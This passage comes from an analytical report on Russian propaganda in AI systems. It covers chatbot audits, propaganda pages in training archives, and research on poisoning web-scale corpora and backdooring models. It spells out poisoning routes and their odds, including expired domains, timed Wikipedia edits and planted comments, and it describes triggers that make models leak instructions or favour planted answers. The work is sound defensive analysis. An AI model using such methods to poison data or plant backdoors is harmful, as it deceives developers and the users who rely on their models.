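In February 2026, twenty of the sites reported that Ukraine's president had told Belgium's prime minister by phone that the situation at the front was catastrophic. The story came from the website of a Belgian entertainment radio station. No other Belgian or Ukrainian outlet reported the call, and DFRLab thinks it probably never took place. An AI system searching for the call could find twenty pages that all went back to one article.

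People often quote the network's output as 3.6 million articles in 2024. That figure comes from the American Sunlight Project, which counted the articles on ten randomly chosen sites over 48 hours each, found 2,134, and scaled up to a network of 97 sites:

$$\frac{2{,}134}{10}\times 97\approx 20{,}700\ \text{articles per 48 hours}$$

Its published result of 20,273 is what 95 sites would give, and it converted this to "more than 3.6 million" articles a year. The error is small, but the estimate is uncertain for other reasons. One Serbian-language site published more than half the articles in the sample. The site aimed at the United States was not in the sample, but it published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten sampled sites together. The real rate may therefore have been much higher.

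The count also dates from January and February 2025, but NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) and *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) both give 3.6 million as the total for 2024. TildeOpen's developers cite the figure as a reason to keep the network out of their model's training data.

CheckFirst, a Finnish company, now counts the articles directly by collecting them from the sites, and it built a public dashboard with DFRLab. DFRLab's *Russia’s Pravda network in numbers* put the total at more than 3.7 million when the dashboard opened. CheckFirst's dataset has since grown from 7 million to more than 15 million articles and covers 88 websites in 47 languages. Some of that growth may come from better collection rather than increased output.

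### The case for machine readers

The American Sunlight Project bases its inference mainly on how poorly the sites work for human readers. They had no search function, photos overlapped the text, and scrolling often failed. The site for the United States received 955 visits in December 2024, and the average visit lasted 29 seconds. Half of the network's 67 Telegram channels had eight followers or fewer. Russian propagandists evidently know how to attract human readers when they want to, since NewsGuard reports that RT, the Russian state broadcaster, has well-designed pages and about 14.4 million visitors a month.

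These facts also fit other explanations. Cheap automation produces poor websites whoever the intended reader is. VIGINUM found that the French site topped Google's results for some narrow searches about current events, and treated this search optimization as a way to reach a wide audience. Its report doesn't mention AI. The Western sites also had somewhat more readers at first, averaging about 31,000 visits each in November 2023.

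The American Sunlight Project points out that the operators created the Western sites soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. But they were already copying Russian sources on very similar sites in April 2022, so ChatGPT can't have inspired the basic design.

The network also serves a purpose that doesn't involve AI, which is to carry material from sanctioned outlets such as RT to readers in countries that block them. The American Sunlight Project itself lists two further motives, saturating the web and making claims more believable by repeating them in several places, and says all its explanations could be true at once. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) adds that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. A contractor that measures success by the number of articles published wouldn't need people or AI systems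 to read them.

The closest thing to a statement of intent comes from John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who produces propaganda in Moscow. He told a roundtable there in January 2025 that by promoting Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". NewsGuard presents the network as an example of this strategy. The remark shows that a propagandist close to Russian officials had the idea. But although the network has spread Dougan's stories, NewsGuard offers no evidence that he runs it, and the Western sites were already a year and a half old when he spoke.

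DFRLab has since said that the operators almost certainly intend to shape chatbots' answers. The evidence is too weak for that claim, since it consists of poor web design, low traffic and another man's speech. It is reasonable to think that the operators now welcome machine readers, especially since the sites give crawlers a full directory of their pages. Nobody has published an internal document or an operator's account that would settle the matter.

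### Two audits with very different results

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the Pravda network. Alyukov and colleagues tested four of the same chatbots a few weeks later.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published 6 March 2025 | Tested 22 April 2025 |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Prompts | 45 (15 claims, three wordings each) | 13 |
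| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated or supported a false claim | 33.6% | 5.0% |
| Linked to a Pravda site | 12.4% | 8.2% |

NewsGuard's rate of false answers is almost seven times the other test's, but its rate of links to Pravda is only one and a half times as high. The chatbots in the two tests therefore found the network's pages at fairly similar rates, and the results differ mainly in how often the chatbots repeated the claims.

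NewsGuard's headline figure of 33% is the share of answers that repeated false claims found on Pravda, whether or not the chatbots got them there. About 151 of the 450 answers repeated a false claim, but only 56 linked to a Pravda story. Two of the chatbots never cite sources, so Pravda may have influenced some answers that didn't link to it. But the network copies nearly everything from elsewhere, so a chatbot could have picked up the same claim from RT or a Telegram post.

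NewsGuard tested each claim with a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a prompt from a "malign actor" trying to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. It did not publish separate results for each type. As a hypothetical example, if chatbots repeated the claims in 10% of answers to neutral prompts, 30% to leading ones and 60% to malign ones, the average would be 33%, even though a person asking a neutral question would get a false answer only 10% of the time.

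Five of Alyukov and colleagues' prompts came from NewsGuard, three were about broad claims that major media had widely debunked, and five were about obscure details that appeared only in Pravda stories. Their average also depends on this mix, and a larger share of obscure prompts might have raised it. They ran each prompt eight times on each chatbot, so the 416 answers cover only 13 questions.

NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim as fact or "only with a caveat urging caution". Alyukov and colleagues counted an answer only if the chatbot confirmed the claim. An answer such as "Some reports say so, but this is unverified" could therefore count against a chatbot in NewsGuard's audit but not in theirs. Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of confusing claims that chatbots repeated with claims that they flagged as disinformation. This criticism is slightly overstated,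 because NewsGuard counts an answer that calls the claim misinformation as a debunking. The criticism is fair for answers with weaker caveats, but NewsGuard doesn't say how many there were.

In the audit by Alyukov and colleagues, about two thirds of the answers that supported a false claim came from Gemini, and nearly all the answers with Pravda links came from Copilot. Across all the products tested, 8% of answers linked to the network, so Copilot must have linked to it in roughly 30% of its own. NewsGuard tested the same four products and six others, including Perplexity, Meta AI and Mistral's le Chat. It did not name the ones that did worst, so nobody can check how the four shared products compared.

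**Timing.** NewsGuard's report explained why several of the claims were false, and the press covered it widely, so by late April a chatbot searching for one of those claims could find the correction. The companies may also have blocked some Pravda sites. In one of NewsGuard's examples, six of ten chatbots repeated a story that Ukraine's president had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. In an informal retest that November, described in an article by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), ChatGPT and Copilot both rejected the story and linked to fact-checkers.

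Both results can therefore be right. NewsGuard came closer to measuring how often chatbots failed under pressure on fresh, obscure falsehoods, while Alyukov and colleagues came closer to measuring how often four popular chatbots endorsed such claims after the publicity. Neither result estimates how often ordinary users receive Russian propaganda, because nobody knows how many of them ask questions like the ones tested.

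### Data voids and grooming

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids, and not grooming, explain the Pravda links they found. Their evidence is the kind of prompt that led to them:

| Prompts | Answers | Pravda links |
|---|---|---|
| Broad claims, widely debunked | 96 | 0 |
| From NewsGuard | 160 | 14 |
| Obscure claims found only in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 |

This is good evidence that the network's pages appear mainly where better sources are missing, as the articles about the Apollo-9 wristband and the hot-dog contest did. Only four of the 34 answers used the links to support a false claim. Of the other 30, about two thirds warned that the claim was unverified or connected it with disinformation, and a third presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports".

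The evidence is less useful for ruling out grooming. Someone who wants to influence chatbots could do so by filling data voids, so both explanations could be true. The researchers reply that the network copies everything and doesn't favour neglected subjects. That counts against careful targeting, but a network that publishes thousands of articles a day will fill some voids by accident.

Their test was also poorly suited to detecting influence through training. They argue that successful grooming would have produced Pravda links across all kinds of prompts. But links mostly come from a chatbot's searches, and a model that had learned a claim in training could repeat it without a link. Gemini's false answers could have come from Pravda content in its training data, from other pages, or from the model's own errors, and the audit can't show which.

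NewsGuard's audit examined only chatbots' answers, several of which cited articles from the previous few weeks that the models had probably found by searching. Some accounts mistakenly treat the audit as evidence about training data. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, for example, cites NewsGuard's figures and says that the network's content ends up in the training data of major chatbots.

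### Russian sources that reach chatbots without Pravda

For *Talking points*, a later audit published by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, Maristany de las Casas (2025) put 15 questions about the war to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in five languages. About 18% of the 300 answers cited a source connected with the Russian state, but only two links led to Pravda sites.

The wording of the question made a large difference. Russian state sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased ones and 24% of answers to questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian position. This supports the suspicion that NewsGuard's leading and malign prompts raised its average. Language made little difference, with Russian state sources appearing in 9 to 12 of the 60 answers in each language.

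These figures can't be compared directly with the 33% or the 5%, because a chatbot may cite RT to report what Russia says. But they do suggest that blocking Pravda's domains would remove only a small part of the Russian state material in answers. Even a blocklist of all Russian domains would have missed one RT article that ChatGPT cited, because the citation was to a repost on an Azerbaijani website.

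Wikipedia may be another route for the network's claims to reach chatbots. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found 1,907 links to the network's sites in 44 language editions. This worried the researchers because developers train models on Wikipedia and chatbots often search it. But 79% of the links were in the Russian and Ukrainian editions, and the most common destination was an old Crimean local news site, so many editors may have been using the sites as sources for regional news. A link also doesn't put the linked article's text into Wikipedia. The number of false statements editors copied matters more, and DFRLab did not count those.

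DFRLab also found 153 Community Notes (corrections that users attach to posts on X) that referred to the network's sites. Most of them cited the network to debunk it, which is another reason not to treat a count of links as a measure of influence.

### Pravda pages in Common Crawl

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) searched Common Crawl, a web archive used to train language models, for English-language Pravda pages. The archive held 37 in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

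DFRLab thinks this will almost certainly skew future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. The total alone doesn't support such confidence. A single Common Crawl release contains about two billion pages, so even if all 40,000 pages were in one release, they would make up only one in 50,000. Many are near copies of each other, which deduplication should remove. The share could still be high on an obscure subject that few other English-language pages discuss. DFRLab also cites an experiment by Anthropic and others in which 250 planted documents were enough to affect large models, though those documents were meant to teach the models a hidden trigger, not a political belief.

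The researchers used a completion test to find out whether a model had already been trained on propaganda. They gave the model the opening sentence of a known article and let it continue. If it produces the rest nearly word for word, the text was almost certainly in its training data, because it could not guess several specific sentences in a row.

The test works best on a base model, which has been pretrained but not post-trained and continues whatever text it receives. A chatbot would be more likely to comment on the sentence or refuse to continue it. DFRLab chose Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base because few base models of that size are public.

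That choice made it impossible to test Pravda. Llama 3.1's training data ends in December 2023, when the network's Western sites were about six months old. Almost a year later, Common Crawl still had only 37 English-language Pravda pages. The model had practically nothing from the network to memorize, so a failed completion would not have been evidence of how later models treat the 40,000 pages. The researchers tested older propaganda instead.

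| Material | In Common Crawl | Did Llama 3.1 complete it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pravda, English | 37 pages in November 2024, about 40,000 a year later | Not testable |
| RT article on "biolabs" | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Yes, almost word for word |
| Doppelgänger's RRN site | Nearly 10,000 pages from 2023 | No |
| Glassbridge news pages | Saved without their text | No |
| Press releases on Glassbridge sites | Saved with their text | Yes, at least one almost word for word |

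The January 2023 RT article promoted the false story that the United States ran secret biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. DFRLab attributes the model's near-perfect completion of the article to its many archived copies. This explanation is plausible because models memorize repeated text more readily. DFRLab doesn't say how many other RT articles it tried, so this one success doesn't show how much of RT's output the model memorized.

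Doppelgänger is a long-running Russian influence operation, and RRN is one of its news sites. Glassbridge is Google's name for a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute Chinese state media through websites that look independent. Pages on RRN and the Glassbridge sites use a script to load the article text after they open. Common Crawl's crawler saves a page's raw code without running scripts, so it archived these pages without their articles, which unintentionally kept the propaganda out of AI training data taken from Common Crawl.

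The same sites also carry paid press releases as plain text. Llama 3.1 reproduced one from CGTN, China's international state broadcaster, about a documentary on the Iraq War. DFRLab counts this as evidence that models have been trained on Glassbridge content. But the release also appeared on PR Newswire, a major distribution service, and Llama may well have learned it there.

### Archived, trained on, memorized, believed

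Distinguishing four things makes DFRLab's results easier to interpret. A page is archived when a crawler has saved it. A model has been trained on the page if the text also passed the developer's filters and entered the training corpus. The model has memorized the page if it can reproduce the wording. The model believes the page's claim, in a loose sense, if it asserts the claim when people ask about the subject in their own words.

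The RRN pages were archived, but Llama 3.1 didn't reproduce them. DFRLab concludes that archiving a page doesn't guarantee that a model will be trained on it. That is true in general, since Meta filters its data, but Llama's failure to reproduce these pages doesn't prove that Meta removed them, because models can reproduce only a small part of their training data. Meta may have trained Llama on thousands of RRN articles that slightly strengthened some associations but left no trace a completion test could find.

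Llama had, however, memorized the RT article, so some copy of it was in the training data. This does not show that Llama would present the story as true. A model can recite a conspiracy theory and still call it false, because it was also trained on the fact-checks. DFRLab did not report asking Llama whether the laboratories existed. It would be fairly easy to ask many times, in different wordings and with no article in the input.

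The evidence shows only that English-language Pravda pages have been archived. Testing whether they also entered models' training data would require a large base model whose training data extends to late 2025 or later, or a developer willing to search its own training corpus.

### State media and what models assert

The best evidence that government propaganda changes models' opinions comes from ordinary state media. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports six studies. One, a comparison across countries, found that models' answers were more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less press freedom. Waight and colleagues note that this is only a correlation. Countries differ in many other ways, including what ordinary people dare to write online.

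An experiment by Waight and colleagues gives firmer evidence that state-coordinated media in training data can change a model's answers. They found such media from China in multilingual training corpora, and further training on it made a model more favourable to the Chinese government. In two audits of commercial models, they also found that questions in Chinese produced more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions than the same questions in English. Those models' training data is secret, so the audits can't show how much of the difference is due to state media.

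In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this material developers might be using. They searched FineWeb, a family of open training corpora built from Common Crawl, and found 118 million articles from state-owned or state-influenced outlets. They divided these outlets into editorially independent ones, such as the BBC, and government-controlled ones, such as RT. Among English-language state media pages, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025.

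The rise looks alarming, but it doesn't mean that controlled media flooded the corpus. State media of both kinds fell from 0.36% of all pages to 0.19%. Multiplying the shares gives the following:

| Share of all English pages | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled outlets | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent outlets | 0.22% | 0.01% |

Controlled outlets grew only slightly as a share of the whole corpus, while independent ones almost disappeared. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp change after 2024 to publishers blocking web crawlers, which independent outlets did far more often. The exact percentages depend on how researchers classify the outlets. The 2025 classification moved the agency behind Voice of America from independent to controlled, but the controlled share still rises from 33% to 82% with the 2022 classification.

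The corpus also contains 8.26 million English pages from Russian state media, about 200 times Pravda's 40,000. That count includes some articles several times, because FineWeb removes duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls. Even so, Russia's established outlets have supplied far more English text to open corpora than the Pravda network, which supposedly exists to supply it.

State media supply a larger share of the text in languages with little other text online. They account for 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones, and in both languages almost 60% of those state media pages come from controlled outlets. State media also supply more than 6% of the pages in Māori and Scottish Gaelic, but all of those come from independent public broadcasters. A developer who removed all state media would lose much of the good text available in some small languages.

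Li and colleagues also tested retrieval by giving models state media articles about territorial disputes. The models' answers shifted towards the claims of the country whose media had published the articles. The effect was strongest for articles in English, which governments mostly write for foreigners. This can happen without grooming if a search returns an article that a state broadcaster published for human readers.

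### Work for Israel

Documented attempts by other governments to influence chatbots are harder to find. One exception is a 2025 filing for work on behalf of Israel, made under the US law that requires agents of foreign governments to register, which mentioned influencing the answers of GPT models. The filing is much stronger evidence of intent than anything researchers have published about Pravda, because the contractor itself declared the aim, but it doesn't show that any chatbot's answers changed. An audit could test that by asking chatbots the same questions before and after the contractor publishes its material, with distinctive markers in the text to show where any new claims came from.

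## How planted text gets into a training corpus

The operators of the Pravda network publish on their own websites and wait for crawlers. Text can also get into a training corpus through websites that belong, or once belonged, to other people. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues studied abandoned web addresses and Wikipedia in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues studied comment sections in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), and followed the planted text further, through the filters that turn crawled pages into a corpus. Neither team put anything into a real dataset, so their results are estimates of what an attacker could achieve.

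### Expired domains

Some training datasets are lists of web addresses rather than copies of the material. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million image addresses with captions, and anyone training on it has to download the images from the original websites. Publishers release lists because storing the images would be expensive and could raise copyright and privacy problems.

After a dataset's list of image addresses is published, a website's owner or anyone who buys the domain when it lapses can replace a listed image. The address stays the same, so people who download the dataset later get the replacement. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the people who compiled the dataset and the people who download it see different content at the same address.

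The team looked up the domains in ten image datasets in 2022 and found expired ones in all of them. Five of the ten give an idea of the range:

| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Share for sale for $1,000 (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 1.19% | 0.12% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
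| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | 0.01% |

By buying lapsed domains, someone could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M for $60, or about 41,000 and 75,000 images respectively. Earlier research suggested that 0.01% was enough for some attacks on image models. COYO-700M was already vulnerable when it was released, because its publishers had taken nearly a year to compile it and some of the domains had lapsed in the meantime.

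The attack affects only people who download the images after the domain changes owners, so the researchers checked whether anyone still downloaded them. They bought six expired domains from each dataset, returned an error message to every image request, and logged who made the requests. In six months they saw more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs of earlier attacks, and found none. The closest case was a domain reseller that returned an advertisement for every image request.

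This attack matters less for language models. The published list includes the captions, so a new domain owner controls only the pictures. Text archives such as Common Crawl distribute the text itself, so later changes to a page don't affect the saved copy. Someone who buys an old domain could still publish new text there for the next crawl, but it would have to pass the same filters as text from any other website.

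### Edits just before a Wikipedia snapshot

The second attack, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning, targets text. Wikipedia discourages crawlers from copying its live site and offers developers complete snapshots instead. Volunteers often revert vandalism within minutes, but if someone inserts a falsehood just before the software copies an article, the falsehood stays in the snapshot even if an editor soon removes it from the live article.

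In 2022 the software copied English Wikipedia in a regular order on a published schedule, and the researchers could usually predict when it would reach an article to within about half an hour. They also examined 18 months of edit history and found that about 32% of reversions took more than an hour. A malicious edit gets into the snapshot only if it is made before the software copies the article and no editor reverts it before then. Allowing for both conditions, the researchers estimated that 6.5% of such edits would end up in the snapshot.

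Carlini and colleagues present this as the ability to poison 6.5% of Wikipedia's articles, but they acknowledge that limits on editing speed and bans on abusive accounts would probably prevent anything on that scale. A more realistic reading is that a single well-timed edit has about a one in fifteen chance of getting in. The researchers chose cautious assumptions, and a persistent attacker could try again at the next snapshot. The estimate also covers only edits that somebody noticed and reverted, and a plausible falsehood that no editor notices doesn't need to be timed to the snapshot.

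### Changes since 2023

After Carlini and colleagues warned the publishers, six of the image datasets added digital fingerprints that reveal whether an image has changed. Three large datasets released after the paper's first version did not have them.

Wikipedia's snapshots have changed too. They used to be scheduled for the 1st and 20th of each month, but the Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* now describes them as monthly and directs people who want article text to a newer export system. In *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, an entry in the foundation's public task tracker, Wikimedia Phabricator, staff justify the new system by its reliability and don't present it as a defence against poisoning. It is unclear whether the new timing is harder to predict.

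Wikipedia also makes up a much smaller share of recent corpora. It supplied more than 75% of the words in the training data for BERT, an early language model from Google, but 1.5% of the Pile, an open corpus from 2020. Ettinger and colleagues report that Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks make up 0.04% of the tokens in the pretraining mix for Olmo 3. They used a copy from March 2023, so later edits could not enter the model through that copy. An attacker who gets a false statement into one snapshot therefore also needs a developer to use that snapshot.

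### The odds for a planted comment

Many more websites have comment sections. Suppose someone posts a comment under a home-improvement article claiming that Halvern, the fictional manufacturer, makes the quietest dehumidifiers. For the comment to enter a training corpus, the page has to accept it, the developer's software has to capture it when it extracts the page's text, and the page has to survive the filters. Graf and colleagues multiply the three chances:

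$$P(\text{included})=P(\text{accepts})\times P(\text{captured}\mid\text{accepts})\times P(\text{kept}\mid\text{captured})$$

$$0.034\times0.719\times0.055\approx0.0013=0.13\%$$

The vertical bars mean "given that", so each chance applies only to pages that passed the previous step. The paper's introduction gives the result as 0.15%, but the published factors multiply to 0.13%.

For the first factor, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release and found traces of comment software on 3.4% of them. For the second, they replaced the comments in saved copies of such pages with planted questions and answers averaging about 38 words, then ran the text extraction tool used for Olmo 3. The planted text survived extraction in 71.9% of cases. For the third, they applied the filters from Dolma 3, the dataset used to train Olmo 3.

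The last factor combines three filters: the general rules on things like length and repetition, the English-only rule and the quality score. Out of 100,000 crawled pages, the numbers fall as follows:

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has a comment section | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Extracted text includes the comment | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| General rules | 28.8% | 704 |
| English only | 40.4% | 284 |
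| Quality score | 47.1% | 134 |

These filters judge the whole page, and a short comment makes little difference to a long article. Of the pages with their original comments, 7.2% survived, compared with 5.5% of those with planted comments, a difference Graf and colleagues don't consider significant. They also had GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but this didn't significantly improve survival. Deduplication made no difference either, because it compared whole pages, and two different articles with the same comment aren't duplicates.

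Many of the pages that failed the second filter were probably in another language. A developer building a multilingual model would want to keep those pages, so a page could be more likely to end up in its corpus.

### What 190,000 attempts would involve

Graf and colleagues use 250 poisoned pages as a target, the number that was enough in the hidden-trigger experiment by Anthropic and others. At 0.13% per attempt, an attacker would need about

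$$\frac{250}{0.0013}\approx190{,}000\ \text{attempts}$$

An attempt here means trying a page picked at random from the crawl. Only about 6,400 of the 190,000 pages tried would have a comment section, so the attacker would post thousands of comments. The automated software that spammers already use could easily do this.

But many comment sections require an account. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment software, only 84,429 (23%) let visitors post without one. If an attacker used only those pages, and they survived at the same rate as the rest, the chance of inclusion would fall to about 0.03% and the number of attempts needed would rise to about 820,000. That is still within the 100,000 to a million attempts that Graf and colleagues consider feasible.

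The separate count also casts some doubt on the 3.4%. The main scan covered 200 archive files. The separate count covered only 100, yet it found twice as many pages with comment software as the main scan found pages of any kind. The researchers don't explain the difference.

### Is the comment route bigger than Wikipedia?

Graf and colleagues conclude that poisoned comments could affect more documents in Dolma 3 than Wikipedia supplies, 0.13% compared with 0.067%. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together account for 6.67 million of the corpus's 9.97 billion documents, while Common Crawl supplies 97%.

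The 0.067% is a share of a finished collection, while the 0.13% is a success rate per attempt. The success rate would equal a share of the corpus only if someone planted a comment on every page in the crawl that accepts one. Ettinger and colleagues started from 252.6 billion captured pages, so if 3.4% accept comments, that would mean commenting on more than 8 billion captures, though many are repeats of the same page. An attacker who reached the target of 250 pages would have affected about one document in 40 million.

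The percentages also have different denominators. Graf and colleagues count pages before filtering, whereas Wikipedia's share is of what remains afterwards. The filters remove most ordinary pages too, so if someone did comment everywhere, the poisoned share of the finished corpus would probably be well above 0.13%. The comparison is therefore good evidence that comment sections offer far more places to plant text than Wikipedia does, but it doesn't show how much of a corpus any real attacker could poison.

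### A partial check on real pages

Nobody has traced planted comments into a real corpus, but researchers have traced pages from tools that some protesters run to feed crawlers machine-made text. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues at the CISPA research centre in Germany found eight public addresses that members of Reddit communities had described as serving such text (*Anti-AI in the Wild*, 2026). Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three of them in the first half of 2026. It stored no tool output from the other five, for reasons that included a block on AI crawlers and a page that loaded its text with a script.

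The team then ran stored pages from one tool through a reconstruction of the filters behind FineWeb, the open corpus in which Li and colleagues counted state media, and 3.0% of the pages passed. At that rate, about one of the 36 pages captured in two of the 2025 crawls should have reached the published corpus. The team searched more than 443 million FineWeb documents from those crawls and found one, with a capture time that matched Common Crawl's record to the second.

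Running archived pages through public filters gave a realistic prediction, which is encouraging for the method. But one page is weak evidence, and it tests only the filtering step. The tools' operators control their own websites, so the result doesn't show whether a stranger's comment would stay up.

The same study suggests that the choice of pipeline could change the estimate a great deal. In a sample of ordinary crawled pages, 8.7% passed FineWeb's filters, compared with 15.3% for C4, an older open pipeline, and 0.2% for DCLM, a much stricter one. Replacing Graf and colleagues' 5.5% with the C4 rate gives an inclusion chance of about 0.37%, or roughly 67,000 attempts for 250 pages. The DCLM rate gives about 0.005%, or roughly 5 million attempts. This calculation is rough because pages with comments aren't typical pages and the pipelines extract text differently.

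### Why advertisements don't get in

Automated advertising also lets anyone willing to pay put text on other people's pages. Graf and colleagues tested this route on 330,567 pages from Common Crawl, which contained more than a million advertising slots. In 92.9% of the slots, the archive had saved only an empty placeholder. Most of the rest contained advertising code that the researchers could not classify, and 0.15% held image banners. They found no text advertisements.

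Like the Glassbridge pages, the slots are empty because an advertising network fills them only when a visitor's browser runs a script.

Some developers use crawlers that do run scripts, so the researchers loaded 10,000 of the pages again in an automated browser. Most slots now filled, but 75.9% held a separate frame, whose contents don't become part of the page's text. Another 5.6% contained text within the page, but it was all topic suggestions generated by Google and stray pieces of code, none of it written by an advertiser.

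The test excluded sponsored articles, affiliate links and advertisements that a site's owner places directly. Sponsored articles are often ordinary text on the page, so a crawler can save them. The promotional posts that GEO companies sell can enter an archive the same way.

### What rewriting removes

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. To test how this affects planted text, Graf and colleagues took pages that had already passed the filters and had GPT-4o mini paraphrase them in the style of Wikipedia. They tried four kinds of planted text. Three used a trigger, which is a distinctive string meant to set off the behaviour later.

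| Planted text | Pages | What survived |
|---|---|---|
| Claim that one company or product is better than another | 300 | Claim: 65.3% |
| Trigger with a harmful answer | 300 | Answer: 70.0%; trigger: 6.7% |
| Trigger with random characters | 257 | 1.2% |
| Trigger with a repeated passage | 310 | 1.0% |

A paraphrase is supposed to change a text's form but keep its meaning. The model dropped the random characters because they had no meaning to keep. A meaningful claim, such as that Halvern makes quieter machines than its rivals, would survive about two times in three. The harmful answers also mostly survived, but usually without the trigger, so a model trained on the rewritten page could still learn harmful material but would be much less likely to learn to produce it when the trigger appears.

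If a developer trained only on rewritten pages, getting 250 planted claims into the corpus would take about 285,000 attempts instead of 190,000. Planting random characters as many times would take more than 15 million attempts. Rewriting doesn't protect a developer who also trains on the original pages. These estimates use rates from one small model given one instruction, and a different rewriter might keep more or less of the planted text.

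### What the estimate leaves out

Graf and colleagues edited saved copies of web pages, because posting on live websites could have harmed the people who run and use them. They tested the posting step on their own installation of WordPress, the software behind 85% of the comment pages they found. With default settings, it published their comments without requiring an account. Real sites often run spam filters or hold comments for approval, and a saved page doesn't show whether they do. The researchers acknowledge that their figure may therefore be too high.

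The formula also doesn't account for whether the crawler returns. The researchers sampled pages that Common Crawl had already visited, but a new comment can enter the archive only if the crawler revisits the page while the comment is still up. If half of all comments got past the spam filters, for example, and the crawler returned in time for half of those, the number of attempts needed would rise from 190,000 to about 760,000.

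Deduplication may help moderators keep a planted comment out of the training corpus even after a crawler has saved it. When Olmo 3's software finds near-identical copies of a page from different crawls, it keeps the newest. If a moderator deleted the comment before the newest crawl, the clean copy replaces the poisoned one. FineWeb removes duplicates only within each crawl, so it could keep both.

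The estimate could also be too low, because it assumes the attacker picks pages at random. An attacker who knew which pages a developer was likely to keep could get more planted text into the corpus.

The largest unknown is what the leading companies do. Their crawlers may visit different sites, and their filters are secret. A company that removed comment sections during text extraction would reduce the second factor to almost nothing. The 0.13% estimate is for one open pipeline and doesn't measure how exposed Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini is.

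### Smaller languages

Carlini and colleagues repeated their Wikipedia analysis for 35 other languages. In 22 of them, a well-timed edit had a better chance of entering the snapshot than in English. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy, which made the timing easier to predict. Some of the lowest estimates also came from small Wikipedias, such as the Slovak and Slovenian ones. Those may understate the risk, because the method is especially cautious where edits are rare. All the estimates predate the change in the snapshot system.

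Developers also depend more on Wikipedia when they have little other text in a language. Google trained the multilingual version of BERT entirely on Wikipedia text in 104 languages.

A determined publisher would also face little competition in a small language. Li and colleagues found that state media, which publish openly, supply 8.3% of the Turkmen pages in FineWeb, compared with 0.2% of the Chinese ones.

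Graf and colleagues expect the same problem with comments, since a given number of them makes up a larger share of a smaller corpus. They could not measure it because their pipeline discards everything that isn't in English. But small languages may have fewer comment sections to post in. In the experiment behind the figure of 250, the number of planted documents also mattered more than their share, at least for hidden triggers, so a small corpus would offer less of an advantage for that kind of attack.

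## What planted documents do to a trained model

Text that gets past the filters still has to change the model, and the change has to survive post-training. Four research teams have tested this by pretraining their own models on data that included planted text. They added the text directly to the corpus, so their success rates don't account for the difficulty of getting a page from the open web into the training data.

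The teams measure planted text by its dose, meaning its share of all tokens in the training data. They measure a model's size by its number of parameters, also called weights.

### What survived post-training

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were planted, and then post-trained the models on clean data to make them helpful and safe.

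The planted texts imitated chats between a user and an assistant. Three sets taught the model a backdoor. When the trigger appeared, the model would write gibberish, repeat its private instructions or comply with a harmful request. A fourth set had no trigger and taught the model to favour one product over a rival, or a false answer over a true one, in any conversation.

After post-training, the poisoned models still differed measurably from clean ones in all of these behaviours except compliance with harmful requests. The strongest effect was gibberish, which some models produced in reply to every prompt when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, these models wrote as well as clean ones. Larger models were more likely to leak their instructions.

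For the preferences, the team used 50 pairs of products and 50 pairs of facts and checked which of two opposing answers the model rated as more likely. The poisoned models leaned consistently towards the planted answer. One 7-billion-parameter model answered that Texas is slightly smaller than California.

The backdoor for harmful requests did not make the models measurably less safe, but its trigger often made their answers incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models, which had only about 5% of a full training run, were too weak to learn the behaviour properly.

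A dose of 0.1% would be 5.9 billion tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining mix. Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker could supply that share through Wikipedia alone. But their estimate relies on an older Olmo corpus in which Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the data, about a hundred times its share in Olmo 3's mix.

The team also tried smaller doses of the gibberish text, and the backdoor still persisted at 0.001%, or about a million tokens.

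### The same 250 documents at every size

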